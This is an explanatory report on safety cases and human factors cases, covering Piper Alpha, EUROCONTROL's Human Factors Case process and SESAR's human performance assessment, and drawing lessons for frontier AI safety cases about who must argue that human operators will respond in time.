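# Human factors cases in air traffic management and other safety regimes, and what they offer AI safety cases

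## What a safety case is and where people enter it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies and armed forces write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, chemical works and military aircraft, often because a regulator will not let the system run without one. Since 2024, researchers and some AI companies have been adapting the idea to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable today.

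All these systems depend on people, such as the crew that flies an aircraft, the technician who isolates a pump, or the air traffic controller who takes over when the computer fails. Several industries therefore want a separate written account of how well people will perform their roles. European air traffic management has the Human Factors Case, a five-stage process from EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation. Nuclear regulators, defence ministries and medical device regulators have their own arrangements. What such an account has to prove depends on the safety case it supports, so this section starts with the safety case.

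### From rules to arguments

The usual British definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument that a system is safe for one particular use in one particular setting. A squadron can try to show that a helicopter is safe for daytime training flights, for example, but nobody can show that it is safe in general. If the squadron later wants to fly with night-vision goggles, it has to check whether the argument still holds, since the crews may need different training. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written for people who have to produce these arguments, reduces the content to five questions: what are we looking at, what could go wrong, how bad could it be, what has been or can be done about it, and what if it happens anyway?

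Under the British test, "acceptably safe" means that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, not that there is none. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a paper by an Australian offshore safety official, explains that controls should be in proportion to the risk and take cost into account. The greater the risk, the more it is reasonable to make an employer spend.

Safety law used to consist mostly of specific instructions. Wilkinson's example is a 1965 British rule that nobody could use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had tested every safety device on it. Such rules can work well for a machine that everybody understands, but they work less well for a one-off chemical plant, because the rule-makers have to foresee what will go wrong there. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended instead that whoever creates a risk should be responsible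 for controlling it, and that the law should set goals and leave the methods open.

The nuclear industry already worked in roughly this way. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the idea to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. By 1965 British nuclear plants needed a licence, and an adequate safety case is one of the standard licence conditions. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974, and after a further disaster at Seveso in Italy, European law began requiring hazardous sites on land to produce written safety reports. Offshore oil and gas remained outside these requirements until 1988.

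### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On the night of 6 July 1988, a gas explosion started a series of fires that destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea run by Occidental. Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* reports that 61 of the 226 people on board survived and that 167 people died, including two members of a rescue boat's crew.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990. When the energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented the report to Parliament, he said the underlying causes were failures of communication and weaknesses in management control, according to Hansard (1990), the official record of debates. Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, and the government had successfully prosecuted Occidental over some of them. But inspectors who look for faults in equipment and paperwork can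 miss poor safety management, and Cullen thought the old system put too little weight on auditing the management.

Cullen's main recommendation was that the company in charge of each installation should submit a safety case. The case would have to cover the company's safety management, its control of major hazards, and its arrangements for refuge, evacuation and rescue. A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. The government agreed, and the regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Australia considered Cullen's report and adopted a safety case regime for its own offshore industry. It also adopted his reasoning that the company writes the case first to satisfy itself that its operations are safe, and only then to satisfy a regulator.

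Safety cases are widely used, but it is hard to establish whether they prevent accidents. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that there is little empirical evidence of their effect, though practitioners mostly think they work. Wilkinson saw well-run installations submit poor cases, and poor installations submit cases that made conditions look better than they were.

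### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is made up of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that someone can judge true or false. Adelard, the firm behind a widely used notation for safety cases, gives the example "Training materials have been reviewed". Evidence consists of tests, analyses and records. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports a claim.

The Military Aviation Authority works through a small example that happens to be about people. The claim is that aircrew are competent to carry out their task. The argument splits it into three smaller claims, each with its own support:

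| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crews are qualified | They passed an approved course under competent instructors | Course approvals, instructors' certificates, training records |
| Crews are current, meaning they have flown recently enough | Before every flight someone checks each person's record against a set minimum, and the squadron has enough flying time to keep everyone above it | Flying orders, monthly logbook checks, records of aircraft availability |
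| Crews are still competent | The squadron assesses them at regular intervals | Orders requiring the assessments, and proof that they take place |

The middle row cites aircraft availability as evidence for a claim about pilots. The argument explains the connection, which is that pilots cannot stay in practice if the aircraft are always in the hangar. Without that explanation, a reviewer would not know why the maintenance record was relevant. The authority borrows a maxim from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, that an argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without an argument is unexplained.

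The case needs evidence of the monthly checks as well as the logbook itself, because a logbook shows whether people are current only if someone keeps it up to date. The authority describes this as evidence made of verbs as well as nouns, which here means the checking as well as the logbook. Evidence of continuing activity matters especially for people, because their skills fade and their habits drift, while the strength of a steel beam mostly stays the same.

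The example also has a limit, because showing that a crew is generally competent does not show that it will succeed at a given task. A crew can be qualified, current and recently assessed, and still be unable to do a particular task in the time available when it is needed.

### Three ways people enter the argument

People appear in a safety argument as a source of failure, as a safeguard, and as improvisers when events don't go as planned, and they played all three roles in the Piper Alpha disaster.

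The failure began at about 21.45, when one of two pumps handling condensate, a liquid made up mainly of propane, stopped and would not restart. The operators knew that the other pump was out of service for maintenance but that the work had not begun, so starting that pump looked reasonable. They did not know that another team had removed the pump's pressure relief valve and covered the opening with a metal plate, which nobody had tested for leaks. The permit for that job was in the safety office, where staff filed permits by trade and not by location. The inquiry concluded that the operators most likely brought the pump back into use and that as little as 30 kg of condensate escaped through the plate and ignited. "Operator error" would be a poor description of this, because the decision made sense given what the operators could see. A useful safety case would have examined what the permit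 system allowed them to see.

The safeguard was the fire-fighting system. Its pumps could start automatically, but on Piper Alpha they were switched to manual whenever divers were in the water, in case a diver was sucked into the intake. Diving was so common that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time. A system that looked automatic on the drawings therefore depended on a person going to a pump and starting it. On the night of the disaster, smoke and fire drove back the people who tried to reach the pumps, and the platform's own system put no water on the fires. Macleod and Richardson add that the water might have helped less than hoped anyway, because scale often blocked the nozzles.

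The emergency plan assumed that most people would leave by helicopter, but black smoke covered the helideck within about a minute of the first explosion. Nobody managed to launch a lifeboat. The survivors climbed down knotted ropes or jumped, some from more than 50 metres. At least 81 men waited in the accommodation block and died when it slid into the sea. Cullen thought that far fewer of them might have died if someone had told them to get out any way they could.

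Crews on the neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, also failed to improvise. They could see the fire but went on producing. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* attributes this to a lack of authority, saying that the crews did not feel empowered to stop without instructions from shore. Oil from their platforms flowed back and fed the blaze, and Macleod and Richardson judge that shutting the oil lines sooner would probably have made a difference. A safety case could not have planned for everything that happened that night, but it could have stated who may halt production without asking anyone, and given evidence that the crews believed it. An argument can do little more than this to cover unforeseen events, and many arguments do less.

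### Credited human action

When people serve as a safeguard, a safety case may rely on their actions to keep risk acceptable. An action relied on in this way is a credited human action.

Suppose a pump is filling a fuel tank. When the fuel reaches a certain level, an alarm sounds, and an operator has ten minutes to close a valve before the tank overflows. The safety case credits this action if its argument that overflow is sufficiently unlikely depends on the operator closing the valve. If the case relies instead on an automatic cut-off that is enough by itself, the same action is uncredited, though still useful, because the argument holds without it.

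A safety case can credit the operator's action only if it shows that the operator can complete it within ten minutes. Suppose the operator needs one minute to notice the alarm, two to work out what it means, four to walk to the valve and one to close it. That takes eight minutes, leaving two to spare. If thirty other alarms go off at once and working out what is happening takes six minutes instead of two, the total is twelve minutes and the tank overflows, even though the operator has made no mistake that would warrant discipline. The people trying to reach Piper Alpha's fire pumps were stopped at a different step, because there was no longer a way to get there.

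The safety case also needs a failure rate for the action. If the tank reaches the alarm level once a year and the operator fails one time in a hundred, the site should expect an overflow about once a century, but if the operator fails one time in ten, it should expect one about once a decade. A guess about the operator's failure rate can therefore change the final risk figure tenfold, and that rate is usually among the hardest figures in the case to estimate. It helps to time real operators doing the task on a normal night shift, without the designer watching.

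### Two pairs of meanings to keep apart

*The Human Factors Case*, EUROCONTROL's guidance (Mellett and Nendick, 2007), describes human factors as a discipline that applies knowledge of human abilities and limits to the design of systems, to produce safe and efficient human performance. Human performance is therefore the result that human factors work aims to improve, though the two terms are often used interchangeably. Redesigning the tank alarm so that it stands out from thirty others is human factors work, and an operator closing the valve in eight minutes is human performance. A project can hold every workshop in its plan and still end up with operators who take twelve minutes, so a record of human factors activity is weak support for a claim about performance.

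"Operator" is more confusing. In a control room it means the person at the controls, and Mellett and Nendick use it that way when they ask whether operators could still take over from a failed system. In offshore law, and in Wilkinson's usage, it means the company in charge of the installation. Some AI companies use it for a business customer that builds a product on their model. "The operator will monitor the system" could therefore refer to a trained person watching a screen or to a clause in a contract with a software firm. Using "deployer" for an organisation that builds a product or service on an AI model removes the ambiguity on the AI side. "Operator" then means the person or team that runs or supervises a system in service.

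### Safety cases for frontier AI

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the current interest in AI safety cases to 2024, when Buhl and colleagues and a second group led by Clymer proposed them for frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute began a research programme on them that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety policies. Such a case is meant to show that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in the setting where the company releases it. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths reaches one in ten million. The simplest argument is one from inability, in which tests indicate that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. For more capable models, a developer would have to argue that safeguards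 hold or that the model will not use its abilities to do catastrophic harm. The setup in the sketch includes an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to a member of staff, but the evidence listed (risk reports, expert consultation, capability tests, outside testing and forecasts) does not cover whether that person would notice the flag, understand it or act in time. An inability argument may not need to rely on that person's response, but an argument from safeguards very likely would. Whether a safeguards argument would then need a separate part on people is disputed.

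### Who makes the argument

Older industries have divided the work of arguing for safety in different ways. The Military Aviation Authority explains that in commercial aviation the manufacturer makes the safety argument for the design, the maintenance organisation for the upkeep and the airline for the flying. This division works because airlines fly in a stable and well-understood setting. In British military aviation, where the setting changes with the mission, a single case covers aircraft, people and environment and has one accountable owner. EUROCONTROL's Human Factors Case is separate from the safety case. Mellett and Nendick did not intend it as the human factors part of a safety case, though its findings can inform one.

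Frontier AI is used in settings that change, and no single organisation is responsible for the whole system. The developer knows the model. The deployer designs the screen and decides which warnings appear on it. The operator's employer decides staffing, training and whether the operator has the authority to stop the system. If the system's safety depends on a person noticing something and acting within ten minutes, which of the three should have to argue that the person will, and in which document?

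## EUROCONTROL's Human Factors Case from scoping to review

The Human Factors Case is a process for working out how a change to air traffic control will affect the people who do the work, and for acting on the findings while the design can still change. EUROCONTROL launched it in August 2004 as guidance, so the organisations that run air traffic control don't have to use it. *Support Material for Human Factors Case application* (Dusire, Patterson and Drogoul, 2011) describes the third edition in enough detail for a project team to follow step by step.

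The first edition, by Shorrock, Woldring and Hughes (2004), had four stages. A team identified the issues, did the human factors work, planned how to monitor the system in service, and had an independent assessor review the whole case. Mellett and Nendick reorganised this into five stages in 2007: fact finding, issues analysis, an action plan, carrying out the plan, and an independent review. Under the 2011 edition, teams look for benefits as well as problems, turn their remedies into design requirements, and check the work as they go instead of reviewing it at the end.

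Suppose a control centre wants to warn its controllers earlier about conflicts, which occur when two aircraft are on course to pass closer than the rules allow. Its current alert sounds shortly before a conflict. The new one will turn both aircraft amber on the radar screen six minutes ahead.

| Stage (2011) | Starts from | Who takes part | What they fill in | Question before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
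| 1. Fact finding and scoping | Project plans, procedures, earlier studies | Coordinator, project manager, team members | Forms on the project, the change, expected performance and a first human factors assessment | Do we know what will change, for whom, and on what assumptions? |
| 2. Benefits and issues | The stage 1 forms | The same people, plus controllers, maintenance staff, managers and a human factors expert | The first seven columns of an issue and benefit table | Is the list complete enough, and did the right experts help to write it? |
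| 3. Mitigation | The issue table | Human factors expert, project manager, whoever runs the studies | The last three columns, plus a record of each study | Does each issue have a realistic remedy, with reasons for it? |
| 4. Requirements and validation needs | The finished issue table | Coordinator, project manager, validation team | A requirements table and a validation table | Do the engineers have the requirements, and will a test cover each one? |
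| 5. Monitoring | Documents from the other stages, as they appear | Manager of the Human Factors Case, project manager | The checklists from stages 1 to 4 | Did people follow every step, and are the results good enough to proceed? |

The checklist answers are mostly yes or no, with room for comments, and the project's own people give them.

### Stage 1: what will change, and for whom

The coordinator, who runs the Human Factors Case day to day, reads the project's documents and interviews the project manager. Dusire and colleagues count people, procedures, equipment and organisation as parts of the system, so the coordinator draws the project's boundary around everything that will change. The coordinator also notes any neighbouring system that affects the project or is affected by it.

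For the amber alert, the change form compares the old arrangement with the new one and lists the people affected: controllers, their supervisors, and the technicians who will maintain the software. It also records the assumptions that no more than one alert in five will be false and that the radar data feeding the alert will stay as it is.

Next, the coordinator goes through 11 areas of performance from the European master plan for air traffic management, including safety, capacity and predictability, and marks where the team expects gains or losses. The alert ought to improve safety. It could increase capacity if each controller can handle more aircraft, or reduce capacity if false alerts take up their time.

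The last form uses the "HF Pie", a diagram that divides human factors into six categories. The team votes or agrees on what percentage of its concern to assign to each.

| Category | What it covers | A question about the amber alert |
|---|---|---|
| Human in system | Displays, input devices, alerts, automation | Does amber stand out from the other colours on the screen? |
| Procedures, roles and responsibilities | Working methods, duties, the demands of the task | Must a controller act on the alert at once? |
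| Teams and communication | Team structure, standard phrases, sharing information | If two controllers share a sector, who deals with it? |
| Training and development | Competence, course design, whether training works | Will trainees still learn to spot conflicts unaided? |
| Organisation and staffing | Rosters, supervision, recruitment, personal factors | Will managers use the alert to justify smaller shifts? |
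| Working environment | Layout, lighting, noise, temperature | Can people see amber in this room's lighting? |

An annex divides these categories further, in some places into five or more levels. The entry for item 6.1.4, "Alert signals", is a single line about handling and displaying alarms. The list reminds people where to look, but the experts present have to supply the content.

The categories have also changed. "Recovery from failures" was one of the six in 2004, but since 2007 the working environment has taken its place. In the 2011 edition, recovery from system failure is item 6.2.1.3, under system reliability. A team that works through the whole list will still find it, though perhaps late in the session.

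### Stage 2: finding and scoring the issues

Six to ten people identify most of the issues in a workshop that lasts two to four days. For a small change, or a project short of money, the coordinator can interview experts one at a time or in pairs and then bring them together for a day. The advice on interview length is a little inconsistent, since it allows two to three hours for each interview but also includes a warning against going over 40 minutes.

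The experts describe "operational situations", concrete circumstances where they expect the change to cause a problem or bring a benefit. The facilitator prompts them with "what if" questions, such as Mellett and Nendick's example of what happens if a controller finds a feature so difficult that they stop using it. Dusire and colleagues advise facilitators to write down silly ideas along with serious ones, to avoid raising an eyebrow, and to expect more ideas after the obvious ones run out. They also warn that people who helped build a system may find it hard to admit it has problems.

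In our workshop, one controller imagines a busy afternoon when the amber alert keeps appearing for aircraft she has already told to change course. She imagines starting to dismiss alerts without reading them and eventually dismissing a real one. A colleague has the more ordinary complaint that dismissing an alert takes three clicks.

The group then uses the impacts wheel to work out how each situation affects people. Mellett and Nendick introduced this diagram in 2007 with 12 possible effects on human performance. The definitions in the 2011 edition cover acceptance, trust, health, comfort, error, fatigue, motivation, job satisfaction, situation awareness, changes in skill, workload and stress, as well as perception, memory and decision-making. The group uses the pie to locate a cause and the wheel to describe its effect. False alerts, for example, belong under alert signals in the pie. They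 reduce trust, which leads controllers to miss conflicts and makes the system less safe.

Dusire and colleagues want the group to name the effect and explain its mechanism. The explanation is probably the most useful part of the stage, because the remedy depends on the mechanism. For example, if the controller misses an alert because she no longer trusts it, making it louder will not help.

Finally, the group gives each issue a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for severity, as if nobody had done anything about it. The scales, slightly shortened, are:

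| Score | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | At least weekly, or often enough to seem habitual | Affects many performance areas, with a very high impact on safety |
| 4 | Every operator has experienced it and remembers it | Major effect on one area, or high impact on many (other than safety) |
| 3 | People report it, but only some have experienced it | Performance gets worse, with no risk of harm to people |
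| 2 | Once a year or less | Minor, and noticeable only in unusual situations |
| 1 | A few cases in the system's lifetime | Negligible |

The group adds the two scores and addresses the issues with the highest totals first. This can rank a minor issue above a dangerous one. Suppose our group expects a controller to dismiss a real conflict about once a year. That scores 5 for severity and 2 for likelihood, a total of 7. The three clicks are a weekly nuisance that harms nobody, but they score 3 and 5, a total of 8, and so rank above the missed conflict. Multiplying the scores would widen the gap, giving 10 for the missed conflict and 15 for the clicks. The problem arises because "no risk of harm" and "very high impact on safety" are only two points apart, the same as a yearly event and one that every controller remembers.

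The likelihood scale also relies on staff experience, and nobody has yet experienced the amber alert, so the scores are informed guesses. They are good enough for deciding what to discuss first, but they cannot supply a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task on one occasion.

Before moving on, the team also has to consider whether to tell the people writing the safety case about any of the issues. In our example, it clearly should.

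### Stage 3: choosing remedies

Participants in the workshop have suggested remedies, such as hiding the alert once the controller has dealt with the conflict, or training people to check every alert. A human factors expert now reviews the suggestions, identifies where more evidence is needed, and revises any that look weak. The project manager has to agree to each study, which could range from a literature review to a real-time simulation with working controllers. Every study needs a written plan covering its purpose, participants, method and expected result. Findings are of little use if they arrive after the design is fixed.

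The expert doubts that training will keep people reading the amber alerts when they are usually irrelevant, so the centre runs a simulation in which 12 controllers try one version that hides resolved conflicts and one that does not. If they miss fewer real conflicts when resolved ones are hidden, that is decent evidence for the remedy, but weaker evidence about how many conflicts they will miss on a real shift. Shorrock and colleagues warned in 2004 that controllers can often handle far more traffic in simulations than in real life, partly because they have fewer distractions.

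The team then ranks the remedies, most simply by giving each one the score of the issue it addresses, regardless of how well it works. A poster reminding controllers to read alerts would then rank as highly as a redesign that removed most of the false alerts. The table also has no column for rescoring the issue once the remedy is in place, so it does not show how much risk is left.

Dusire and colleagues tell teams to check that the ranking makes sense, and to discuss cost, redesign and delay with the project manager. They say the manager may have to find a compromise if the best remedy would cost too much, but they regard this as the manager's problem and not one for the Human Factors Case. There is no level of human performance below which the project has to stop.

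The issue table can serve as an issue log, the running list that shows the action, owner and status of each issue, if the team adds columns for owner and status. Without them, the table doesn't show who is fixing the false alerts or whether they have finished.

### Stage 4: requirements and tests

The coordinator now rewrites each remedy as a requirement that engineers can build and test, such as "The system shall remove the amber alert within two seconds after the controller enters an instruction that resolves the conflict." A requirement like "The alert shall be easy to use" is too vague, because two people could disagree about whether the finished alert meets it.

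Requirements can also cover what people achieve with the system. Dusire and colleagues give the example of technicians completing a radar check in an average of ten minutes or less. An average is risky for a task like responding to an alert because it can hide a dangerously slow response. If nine controllers respond in 10 seconds and the tenth takes three minutes, the average is still only 27 seconds. It would be safer to require, say, that controllers begin to resolve 95% of genuine conflicts within 30 seconds in busy traffic. Another of their examples is that at least 80% of controllers rate their satisfaction as high or very high. These ratings are some evidence of whether people will accept a new tool, but very little evidence of whether they will respond in time.

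The coordinator also sets out what the tests need to show. The two overall claims are that the role given to people suits human capabilities and that their contribution supports the performance expected of the system. The evidence should show that the remedies work without causing new problems and that the promised benefits are real.

This is the closest the process comes to the claims and evidence of a safety case, but at this stage the team produces only a plan for the tests. Another group may carry them out much later, and Dusire and colleagues tell the coordinator to follow up the results before treating the case as finished. Until then, all the tables can be filled in before anyone has shown that any of the remedies work.

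### Stage 5: checking the work

In the third edition, stage 5 runs from the beginning. The manager of the Human Factors Case checks that people have followed each step, that there are enough resources, and that the assumptions from stage 1 still hold. The manager also passes information to other teams, including the team writing the safety case, and records lessons for next time.

Suppose another department upgrades the centre's radar while the alert is in development. The assumption that the radar data would stay the same is now false, and some of the test results may no longer apply. Stage 5 gives the manager a reason to look for such changes, but they will find out about this one only if the other department mentions it or they think to ask.

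Checking as you go is better than finding a gap at the end, but the main checkers are now the manager of the Human Factors Case and the project manager, who are checking their own work. Both earlier editions ended with an independent assessment or review, whereas the third mentions independence only in passing. The third edition also lacks the first edition's stage for monitoring the system in service, although teams can repeat the process at any point up to decommissioning. In our example, somebody needs to count the false alerts after the first month of real traffic, and that job is easy to leave out.

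### What "case" means here

Mellett and Nendick distinguish the Human Factors Case from the human factors part of a safety case, and state that it is not a quantitative measurement tool. Dusire and colleagues define a case, in a footnote, as a structured way to describe how a concept affects a group of stakeholders, which is much weaker than an argument that a system is acceptably safe. Even the final sign-off in the 2007 edition only verifies that people have done the work.

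A reviewer who receives a Human Factors Case for the amber alert can expect a list of issues, reasons for the chosen remedies, requirements, and perhaps some test results, but not an estimate of how often controllers will miss an alert or an argument that misses will be rare enough. The safety case has to provide both if it relies on controllers responding to the alert. The Human Factors Case can still identify issues for the safety case to address. *Managing HF Issues for ATM Projects*, an undated web summary of the process, lists such issues among the main outputs of the process.

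Shorrock and colleagues had good reason to want something broader than safety, since they could point to large air traffic projects that ran into trouble over staffing or illegible displays after their safety cases had been approved. Comparing the two documents, they put software, hardware and power supply in the safety case, workload and fatigue in both, and trust, boredom and usability in the Human Factors Case alone. More surprisingly, they also put the prediction of human error in the Human Factors Case alone, because they say safety cases often fail to use it effectively. They list situation awareness and recovery from failures under both, each with a question mark.

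### FASTI and Maastricht

*HF Case Workshop Report* (Mellett and Nendick, 2008) records comments on the process from about 100 practitioners at a meeting in Brussels in November 2007. Two talks at the meeting described projects that had used the process.

The first was FASTI, a EUROCONTROL programme to coordinate the introduction of new controller tools across Europe, including tools that predict conflicts. It applied the Human Factors Case from August 2005 to April 2007 and identified 66 issues. The work produced good practice guidelines, an analysis of the mental work in controllers' tasks, and a final report. Chris Brain, who presented the work, said that it had given the programme a clear focus on human factors and had offered solutions. Because FASTI dealt with tools in general rather than a particular control room, each country's provider would have to use the 66 issues as a checklist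 when it installed its own version. The count shows that the process can identify many issues, but not how many were resolved or whether controllers performed better as a result.

The second was a new flight data processing system at Maastricht, EUROCONTROL's own control centre for upper airspace. It involved modifying 11 existing systems. The programme had a full safety case from the start, but the Human Factors Case began 3.5 years in. Staff had considered the first edition in 2004 and rejected it because its forms were not ready. They worked through stages 1 to 4 of the second edition between December 2006 and November 2007.

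Herman Baret, who presented the Maastricht work, called it a positive experience overall but said the late start had prevented the centre from getting the full benefit. He recommended doing stage 1 before inviting suppliers to bid, when the findings can still affect what the centre buys, and continuing to monitor after the system enters service. He also advised keeping the Human Factors Case separate from the safety case. He thought specific studies of controllers' workload were desirable but might slow the project down. Starting late leaves the least time for the studies most likely to reveal a serious problem.

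People involved in the projects gave both accounts at an event that EUROCONTROL held to launch the second edition, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. The discussion groups at the event were more critical. They wanted clearer rules for setting priorities, worried about duplicating the safety case, and listed "hijacking" of the process among the challenges. They also asked for a way to capture benefits, which the third edition added. In the keynote address, Peter Jorna said that the method was strong on organisation and communication but needed more focus on tasks. He may have had in mind cases like the amber alert, where a team can discuss trust, training and lighting at length without writing down what the controller has to do in the six minutes before the conflict and how long each step takes.

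### Changes that go ahead without it

By 2022, the Expert Group on the Human Dimension (EGHD), which advises the European Commission on air traffic management, had concluded that changes to the system were still being made with too little consideration for people. EGHD's *Human factors integration in ATM change management* (2022) includes 11 case studies from members' experience, and in 7 of them human performance problems arose at deployment.

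The members chose the cases, partly to support a concern they had already expressed, and supplied more evidence about the failures than the successes, so it does not follow that nearly two in three changes go wrong. It is also unclear from the accounts whether anyone had prepared a Human Factors Case, so they cannot be used to judge whether the process works. They are more useful as examples of what goes wrong. One provider installed cameras so that controllers could run an airport remotely, then found that they could not see the far end of the runway. Another added de-icing requests to an airport planning tool. The tool then produced such unreliable start-up times that controllers went back to working manually in the morning rush, and supervisors cut traffic by 40%.

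In the most worrying case, a control centre upgraded its radar in 2013 as part of a European plan under which aircraft would all transmit the same identification code, 1000. The centre had already set its short-term conflict alert to ignore that code, to avoid false alarms from garbled signals. After the upgrade, the alert ignored real conflicts involving those aircraft, and the controllers did not know. The fault took three months to correct, and the controllers lost trust in the alert.

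A good Human Factors Case might have caught this, since stage 1 includes a search for neighbouring systems that the project could affect. But someone has to decide to start one, and a project that seems to have no effect on people is the least likely to get one. The developers assumed that the radar upgrade would not affect operations. EGHD recommends that providers verify such assumptions, and that staff outside a project have a way to raise concerns with its team. Either might have helped here, provided that someone who knew the alert's settings heard about the upgrade.

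Use of human factors methods was uneven in 2022. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, required its projects to follow a later process developed partly from the Human Factors Case. EGHD found that some providers of daily services had mature human factors teams, but many did not. It knew of no published study showing that these providers applied either process consistently.

EGHD put part of the blame on Regulation 2017/373, the EU law that covers changes to air traffic systems. In October 2022, the regulation's section on human factors for air traffic control dealt with stress, fatigue, rosters and the use of psychoactive substances, which concern the controller's condition rather than the design of the equipment. A separate part required providers to consider the human element when they assessed the safety of a change. EGHD welcomed this but objected that the text did not mention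 human factors integration, the management of human factors work throughout a project. A reader without a human factors background might conclude that the ordinary safety assessment was enough. EGHD also thought that countries applied the regulation inconsistently, and it asked the Commission to promote human factors integration, either by amending the regulation or through a decision by the EU's aviation safety agency.

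Florence Reuzeau of Airbus told the 2007 workshop that cockpit certification already had its own human factors requirement, in addition to the general safety rule. Aircraft manufacturers therefore had to satisfy a specific human factors rule when they showed a pilot an amber warning, but no such rule applied to control centres when they showed one to a controller.

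## SESAR's argument tree for human performance

The first development phase of SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, ran from 2009 to 2016 and brought together air traffic providers, aircraft manufacturers and equipment suppliers, each with its own way of handling human factors. To give them a common method, specialists in the programme developed the Human Performance Assessment Process between 2010 and 2014, building on EUROCONTROL's Human Factors Case and other existing methods.

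The biggest change from the Human Factors Case is that every SESAR project team starts from the same set of claims about people and has to find evidence for the ones that apply. In a Human Factors Case, the people in the workshop decide which concerns to raise, using the HF Pie as a memory aid.

The evidence a project needs depends on its maturity. V1 covers early design, V2 covers more detailed work on the concept, and V3 covers the last work before industry starts to build the product. Reviewers check a project before it moves up a level. A V1 project might need only a workshop on who does what, while a V3 project would normally put working controllers in a realistic simulation. The process stops at V3, so it does not cover how people perform with the finished system in service.

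### The claims in the tree

*Effectiveness of the application of the Human Performance Assessment Process in SESAR* (Biede and Pelchen-Medwed, 2017) describes a tree with four main branches. SESAR calls every entry an "argument" but defines the term as a human performance claim that has to be proven, so in safety case vocabulary the entries are claims.

| Branch | What it covers | One of its detailed claims |
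|---|---|---|
| 1. Human roles | Responsibilities, working methods, tasks | Working methods cover degraded modes, when part of the system has failed |
| 2. Human and system | Division of work between people and machines, technical performance, displays | Trust in the automated functions is appropriate |
| 3. Teams and communication | Who is in the team, who does what, how they communicate | Team members share a sufficient awareness of the situation |
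| 4. Transition factors | Acceptance, skills, staffing, recruitment, training | The project has considered the effect on job satisfaction |

Some of these claims are much harder to support than others. A project can support the claim about job satisfaction by considering the subject, but to support the claim about trust, it must find out how controllers behave both when the automation is right and when it is wrong.

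The first branch starts from claim 1, that the role of the human is consistent with human capabilities and limitations. One of the claims under it is 1.1, that people's roles and responsibilities are clear and exhaustive. Claim 1.1 depends on 1.1.1, that the description of roles covers everyone affected, and 1.1.2, that it covers all their tasks. For each detailed claim, the process gives suggested activities and the evidence required.

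For the amber conflict alert from the previous section, a team could support 1.1.1 by holding a workshop to list everyone whose work will change, then checking that list against the written roles. The evidence would be a description of roles that includes supervisors and technicians as well as controllers. That description is useful, but it doesn't show that people can do the work, so claim 1 depends far more on 1.3, that people can achieve their tasks in normal, abnormal and degraded conditions. Supporting 1.3 would probably take a simulation in which controllers respond to the alert in busy traffic and the alert sometimes fails.

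A fixed tree makes it harder to overlook an issue. Recovery from system failure was deep in EUROCONTROL's list of factors, but SESAR's tree gives degraded modes their own numbered claim, and someone has to record a result against it. But the tree does not specify how much evidence is enough. It uses words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", so each project has to choose its own success criteria.

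### Four steps and three documents

In step 1, human factors specialists read the project's documents and talk to its developers until they can state what will change, for whom, and on what assumptions. In step 2, they select the claims in the tree that the change affects. They also ask the people involved about likely issues and benefits, rank these, and choose activities to investigate them.

Step 2 produces the human performance assessment plan. For each activity, the plan sets out the claims and issues to address, the method, the timetable and the evidence that would count as success. It then becomes part of the project's overall validation plan, so that the project can also use a simulation it has already budgeted for to study human performance.

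In step 3, the specialists carry out the activities and turn the results into recommendations and requirements. A recommendation still needs further analysis, while a requirement is settled enough to go into the specification. Step 4 brings the findings together in the human performance assessment report, which includes a view on whether the project is ready for the next level. Throughout the project, the specialists also keep an issue log, called the human performance log, which is a spreadsheet of issues, proposed remedies and results.

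### One claim in a published report

SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 53B SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3* (2023) includes a complete assessment report, by the Italian firm Deep Blue, on improved tools for predicting conflicts and suggesting solutions. The improvement comes from aircraft sending their own predicted flight paths to the ground. Controllers tried versions of the tools in four sets of real-time simulations in 2022. The entries for claim 1.2.3, shortened here, run as follows:

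| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Working methods cover degraded modes of the air traffic system |
| Issue | If the methods are unclear, controllers may make more errors, which would harm safety |
| Planned activity | List the degraded conditions with safety and operational specialists, check that the methods cover them, and fill any gaps |
| Activity carried out | Stakeholder workshop |
| Evidence | The exercises did not include degraded scenarios by design. In some runs the aircraft's data was lost, the tools warned the controllers and went back to their older way of working, and the controllers coped |
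| Requirement | Train controllers in the new tools |
| Status | Open |

"Open" is the right status because the evidence covers only a complete loss of data, which the tool can detect and warn the controller about. If the data is corrupted, the tool may go on displaying a wrong prediction that looks normal. The assessors acknowledged that they had not tested this case.

The report ends with a checklist of 14 questions about the project's maturity. One is whether end users have tested the solution in sufficiently realistic conditions, including degraded ones. The assessors answered "Yes", then noted in the comments that they had only partly addressed degraded modes. Elsewhere they wrote that future work should investigate degraded scenarios, but they left this out of both their eight formal recommendations and the checklist's next steps. Someone who reads only the answers would not learn of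 the gap, and the team that takes over at V4 could easily overlook it.

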